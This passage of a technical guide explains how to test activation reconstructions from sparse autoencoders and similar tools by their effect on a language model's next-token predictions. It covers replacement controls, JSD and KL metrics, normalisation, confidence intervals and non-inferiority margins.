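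The write-up should state the layer and whether reconstructions replaced the activation at one position or at all of them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such details matter when testing circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers believe perform a particular task. They tested a circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how much of the correct name's lead in logits remained, which the original study had reported as 87%. Scores were consistently lower when they replaced activations at every token position instead of following the positions specified in the circuit.

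Temperature is a number by which software divides the logits before the softmax, usually to make sampled text more or less varied. It should be 1 in every run because other values change JSD, though they don't affect argmax match or top-10 overlap. In the flattening example from earlier sections, JSD is 0.050 nats at a temperature of 2, 0.149 at 1 and 0.186 at 0.5.

All runs should also use the same numerical precision, and the metrics should be computed in 32-bit. Tao and colleagues computed them in 32-bit even when the model ran in 16-bit. They had to run Pythia-1.4B itself in 32-bit because their first 16-bit evaluation produced non-finite logits.

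To find the noise floor, the experimenter repeats the original run but overwrites the activation with its own stored copy. In Deshpande's check, this reproduced every logit exactly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports a similar check on image classifiers, with an average KL of 0.0000008 and identical predictions. If the repeat run matches the original's top token at only 97% of positions, the code may have a fault, or the two runs may differ in precision or in how they batch the texts. Until someone fixes this, a reconstruction that matches at 96% may be almost perfect.

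### The procedure

The pseudocode below substitutes at one position per run. Substituting at every position means replacing the whole layer's activations at once and scoring all the predictions.

```
for each text, and each chosen position i:
    h, p = run the model normally        # activation and next-token distribution
    h_hat = rebuild(h), stretched to the length of h
    error = h_hat - h

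    replacements = {
        repeat:          h               # noise floor
        reconstruction:  h_hat
        mean:            average activation over many other texts
        zero:            0
        other text:      an activation from a different text
        random error:    h + length(error) * random unit vector
    }

    for each name, r in replacements:
        q = run the model with r in place of h
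        save text, i, name,
             argmax match, top-10 overlap, JSD(p, q), KL(p, q),
             margin of p, entropy of p
```

Saving a row for each position, instead of running totals, lets the experimenter calculate medians, groups and uncertainty later without running the model again.

### What each control rules out

Replacing an activation with the mean activation removes whatever varies between texts and keeps what all activations share. If a reconstruction does no better than the mean, the metrics give no evidence that it carries anything specific to the text. An NLA's reconstruction is scaled to the original activation's length, so a fair comparison requires scaling the mean to that length too.

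Replacing an activation with zero also removes the part it shares with other activations. Later layers may depend on that part, which is why zero usually does more damage than the mean. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

The choice of replacement activation can decide whether a component seems to matter. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes the share of characters so far that are an "x". The network uses one of its connections only for information about each token's position, which is the same for every text. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the computation.

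An activation from another text has a realistic length and direction, so substituting it tests whether any ordinary activation would have led to the same predictions. It can distort the predictions more than the mean activation does, because it carries wrong information instead of none. The test is more specific if the substitute comes from a position with the same current token, since the two activations then differ mainly in their information about the context.

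*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives evidence that realistic replacements matter. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by swapping a key name for a similar one or by adding random noise to the name's input vector. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the layers that seemed most important had peak effects 2 to 5 times as large with noise as with swapped names. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. Adding noise split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%, while swapping names kept the pattern and only exchanged the names' roles. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information, and they recommend swapping names where possible.

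For an NLA, the equivalent of an activation from another text is a shuffled description. The reconstructor receives a description of one text's activation, and the experimenter compares its output with the activation from a different text. The open replication on Qwen2.5-7B used this control on 2,000 texts at all 28 layers. It also used a weaker control, in which the reconstructor received descriptions of random vectors. Correct descriptions gave better reconstructions than random-vector descriptions at every layer, but they did not clearly do better than shuffled ones at the first two layers and the last. At those three layers, the descriptions seem to have conveyed general features of the layer's activations and little about the particular text. The replication scored only the rebuilt vectors, but the same control works for next-token predictions.

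### Errors of the same size

A random error of the same length tests whether the direction of the reconstruction's error matters. The experiments on GPT-2 showed that a random direction is an easy comparison, so a control that keeps more of the real error's structure is worth adding.

Kousar and Zia made such controls by rearranging the real error. They replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its mean, which changes the running activation by some vector. They then applied the same vector with its coordinates shuffled, which kept its length but meant it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference across blocks of between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points (90% interval). In DeiT-Small, removing a block's real output reduced accuracy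 by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the test can detect a difference where there is one.

Shuffling can put a large value into a coordinate that is normally small, so Kousar and Zia also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which keeps every magnitude in place. However, this leaves about half of the coordinates unchanged, so the control stays closer to the real error. They averaged the shuffling results over ten runs because a single shuffle could move the pooled difference by several hundredths of a point.

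Different controls can lead to opposite conclusions. Tao and colleagues measured how much the change caused by skipping a layer grows or shrinks on its way to the output. In fully trained Pythia-160M, this change shrank about 3% more than changes in random directions, but about 3% less than changes taken from other tokens in the same text. Someone using only random directions might have concluded that the model specifically corrects for a missing layer.

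Comparisons between two models, layers or stages of training also need to account for the size of the change to the activation. Tao and colleagues found that JSD rose over the training of Pythia-160M. This could mean that later layers had become more sensitive, but the contribution missing from the skipped layers had also grown, from 0.39 to 0.59 relative to the size of the activation.

To separate the two explanations, Tao and colleagues scaled both changes, for each token and layer, to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the smaller of their two relative sizes. They measured the size again after rounding to 16 bits, since the later layers receive the rounded vector. At matched sizes, average JSD fell over training from 0.0290 to 0.0264 nats. The result depended on the scale, as JSD rose by 0.0013 at 25% and fell by 0.0086 at 100%.

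The same method works for reconstructions. If an NLA has a higher JSD on one model than on another, the experimenter can shrink the larger error by substituting h + s(ĥ − h), with s chosen to make the relative errors equal. If the gap in JSD disappears, the difference in error size probably explained it. The unmatched JSD should still be the main result, because it measures the reconstructions the NLA produces.

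### Putting scores on a common scale

Normalising a score expresses it as a share of the distance from a control to a perfect copy:

share recovered = (reconstruction − control) / (perfect score − control)

In an invented example, the reconstruction has an average JSD of 0.06 nats and an argmax match of 0.82. Replacing it with the mean activation gives a JSD of 0.40 nats and an argmax match of 0.10.

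JSD recovered = (0.06 − 0.40) / (0 − 0.40) = 0.85

argmax match recovered = (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.80

These shares depend on the control. If replacing the activation with zeros gave a JSD of 0.60, the same reconstruction would recover 0.90. The shares also depend on the scale of the metric. The share recovered is only 0.61 when computed from the square roots of the two average JSDs, so 0.85 does not mean that the reconstruction kept 85% of the information.

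Normalised scores such as loss recovered can also make different tools look alike. Ognev and colleagues avoid this by reporting KL as well. Averaged over four models, their shared SAE recovers 0.957 of the loss relative to the mean activation, and SAEs trained separately for each model recover 0.963. But the shared SAE's KL is 20% higher, at 0.330 nats compared with 0.274.

The share recovered also depends on whether JSDs are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the mean activation gives JSDs of 0.40 and 0.001 at two positions, and the reconstruction gives 0.04 and 0.003. Averaging first gives a share recovered of 0.89. Dividing at each position gives 0.90 and −2, which average to −0.55, because the error at the second position, though negligible, is three times the baseline there.

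Miller and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Scores for the GPT-2 circuit were substantially higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. They saw the spread as a weakness of the circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that the extreme scores are largely harmless, because they occur mostly where the full model's preference is weak and the calculation therefore divides by a small number. Experiments on reconstructions should usually average before calculating a percentage, and use raw JSD to study individual positions.

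### Averages that hide bad positions

Ognev and colleagues' results for SPARC and another earlier method, USAE, show how a single bad case can distort a mean:

| KL, nats | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAE | 0.503 | 0.712 | 0.471 | 0.375 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.501 | 0.613 | 0.522 | 4.501 | 1.534 |

SPARC's mean is three times USAE's, even though the two are about equally good on three of the four models. A few positions can raise the mean JSD in the same way, so the median and the average over the worst tenth of positions are worth reporting beside it.

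For argmax match, each position scores 0 or 1, so a median over positions shows only whether most positions match. The experimenter can calculate a match rate for each document instead, but rates based on few positions vary a lot by chance. With ten positions per document and a true match rate of 0.82 in every document, the tenth of documents with the lowest measured rates would average about 0.59.

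Tokens that are easy to predict can also dominate an average. Suppose a reconstruction keeps the top token at 98% of positions where the model is confident and at 60% of other positions. Its argmax match is 0.87 on text where 70% of positions are confident, and 0.75 on text where 40% are. Reporting the two groups separately shows that the reconstruction works equally well on both texts.

The groups should depend only on the original run, so that every reconstruction has the same positions in each group. Tao and colleagues divided the Pythia-160M positions at leads of about 0.30, 0.70, 1.28 and 2.41 logits, which made the five groups equal in size at the early checkpoint. Also grouping by entropy separates positions that have the same lead but different numbers of plausible tokens. If p gives its top two tokens 0.55 and 0.45, only those two are plausible, but if it gives them 0.15 and 0.05,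 many others may be, and top-10 overlap will probably be lower.

### How uncertain is the result?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty for the circuits they find. For argmax match, a rough interval takes one line. With a rate of 0.82 over 500 independent positions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 0.034

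Positions from the same document are usually not independent, because a document may be easy or hard throughout. With m positions per document and a correlation of ρ between their results, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 50 documents with ten positions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is √1.9, or 1.38, and the margin becomes 0.046. The 500 positions give about the same precision as 263 independent ones.

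Adding more documents narrows the margin more than using longer ones. With 500 positions in total, the margin would rise to 0.11 if they came from only five documents and fall back to 0.034 if each came from a different document.

A bootstrap over documents also gives a confidence interval, needs no formula and works for every metric. The experimenter draws 50 documents at random from the 50, with replacement, and recalculates the score. This is repeated several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing individual positions instead would ignore the correlation within documents and make the interval too narrow.

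An experiment that tests two reconstructions on the same positions should report a confidence interval for the difference between them. Suppose their match rates are 0.82 and 0.80 over 500 independent positions. Both keep or both lose the top token at 470 positions, the better one alone keeps it at 20, and the worse one alone keeps it at 10. The margin of error on the difference is then 0.021, compared with 0.049 if they had been tested on separate samples of 500 positions.

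A confidence interval reflects variation only in whatever the experimenter resampled. Tao and colleagues resampled six training runs of Pythia-160M, so their interval shows how much the result varies between runs. They had only one run of OLMo-2 7B, so for that model they could resample only passages of text. Prompt wording is another source of variation. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that prompts with different templates led to two groups of circuits with almost no overlap. A result from prompts that share one template may therefore have a narrow interval and still not hold for other templates.

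### Deciding in advance how much worse is acceptable

Some experiments aim to show that a new tool that uses less compute or is more readable is about as good as an existing one. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out the new tool being worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, since a small experiment will often miss a real one.

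Suppose a new NLA's average JSD is 4% higher than the old one's, with a 95% interval from 3% lower to 12% higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but the new NLA fails a test that allows it to be at most 10% worse, because the interval extends to 12% worse.

To meet Deshpande's 1% margin, all three pairs of SAEs needed a 95% interval for the ratio of KLs that ended below 1.01. The highest ended at 0.993. Each interval came from resampling whole passages 10,000 times. The same SAEs did worse on choices between names, so an experimenter who cares about a particular task should set a separate margin for it.

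Justifying the margin is the hard part. Kousar and Zia wanted to show that real and shuffled changes did equal damage, so they needed a margin in both directions. They chose 0.10 percentage points of accuracy after a pilot but before the main runs. One reason was that results for a single block varied across shuffles with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points, so a smaller effect would be hard to tell apart from variation due to the choice of shuffle.

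They also point out that a fixed margin is easy to meet when no change does much damage. Removing one block from their smallest model lowered performance by only 0.34 points on average. For a reconstruction, this problem can be avoided by setting the margin as a share of the JSD produced by substituting the mean activation. With a 5% share, the margin is 0.02 nats at a layer where the mean gives 0.40 nats, and 0.001 nats at a layer where it gives 0.02.

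### Choosing the metric for the purpose

The main advice on metrics for activation patching comes from work on finding which components matter for a task, where Heimersheim and Nanda warn that rank-based scores can mislead. When several components each raise the right answer's logit, such a score credits only the one that pushes it into first place, and the others seem unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda consider these scores more suitable for a final check of whether the model gets the answer right. Rank-based scores can also mislead during the development of an SAE or NLA, where an improvement may bring many predictions closer to the original without restoring a single top token.

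Zhang and Nanda, and later Heimersheim and Nanda, prefer the difference between two answers' logits when the task has a right answer and a clear alternative. This metric ignores changes that raise or lower both logits equally. It can mislead if a substitution damages the model generally, because a fall in the wrong answer's logit looks like a gain for the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking each answer's logit separately. Both pairs of researchers consider KL reasonable for comparing whole outputs. Neither paper discusses reconstructions, but a general test of a reconstruction compares whole outputs, so their reasoning supports using KL or JSD as the main score.

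Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend computing several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with running the model. More recently, Gong and colleagues tried several replacement activations too. They ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups, replacing activations with zero, the mean, a randomly drawn activation and Gaussian noise in turn. They scored each ranking by the chance that it put a known backup above another head. Removing heads one at a time gave scores from 0.60 with zero to 0.75 with the mean. Their own method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across the four replacements, which is much better evidence than a high score with only one.

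The table lists a main metric for each common purpose, with the other results that readers need to interpret it.

| Purpose | Main metric | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the model would still choose the same next token | Argmax match | Rates by margin, and the noise floor |
| Test whether the likeliest alternatives survive | Top-10 overlap | Weighted overlap or JSD |
| Measure the overall change in predictions | Mean JSD, with its units | Median, worst tenth, and the mean-activation control |
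| Rank poor reconstructions, or detect lost rare tokens | KL(p, q) | Median, and the precision used |
| Compare layers or models | JSD recovered relative to the mean activation | Raw JSD for the reconstruction and the control |
| Find out why one reconstruction changes predictions more than another | JSD at matched error sizes | Unmatched JSD, and at least two kinds of same-size error |
| Test one particular choice | Difference between the two answers' logits | Each answer's log probability |
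| Measure the effect on prediction quality | Rise in loss | KL(p, q) |
| Measure the effect on long outputs | Task accuracy over complete outputs | Argmax match per token |
| Show that a new tool is no worse than an old one | Ratio of average JSDs or KLs, with an interval | The margin, when it was fixed, and results on important tasks |
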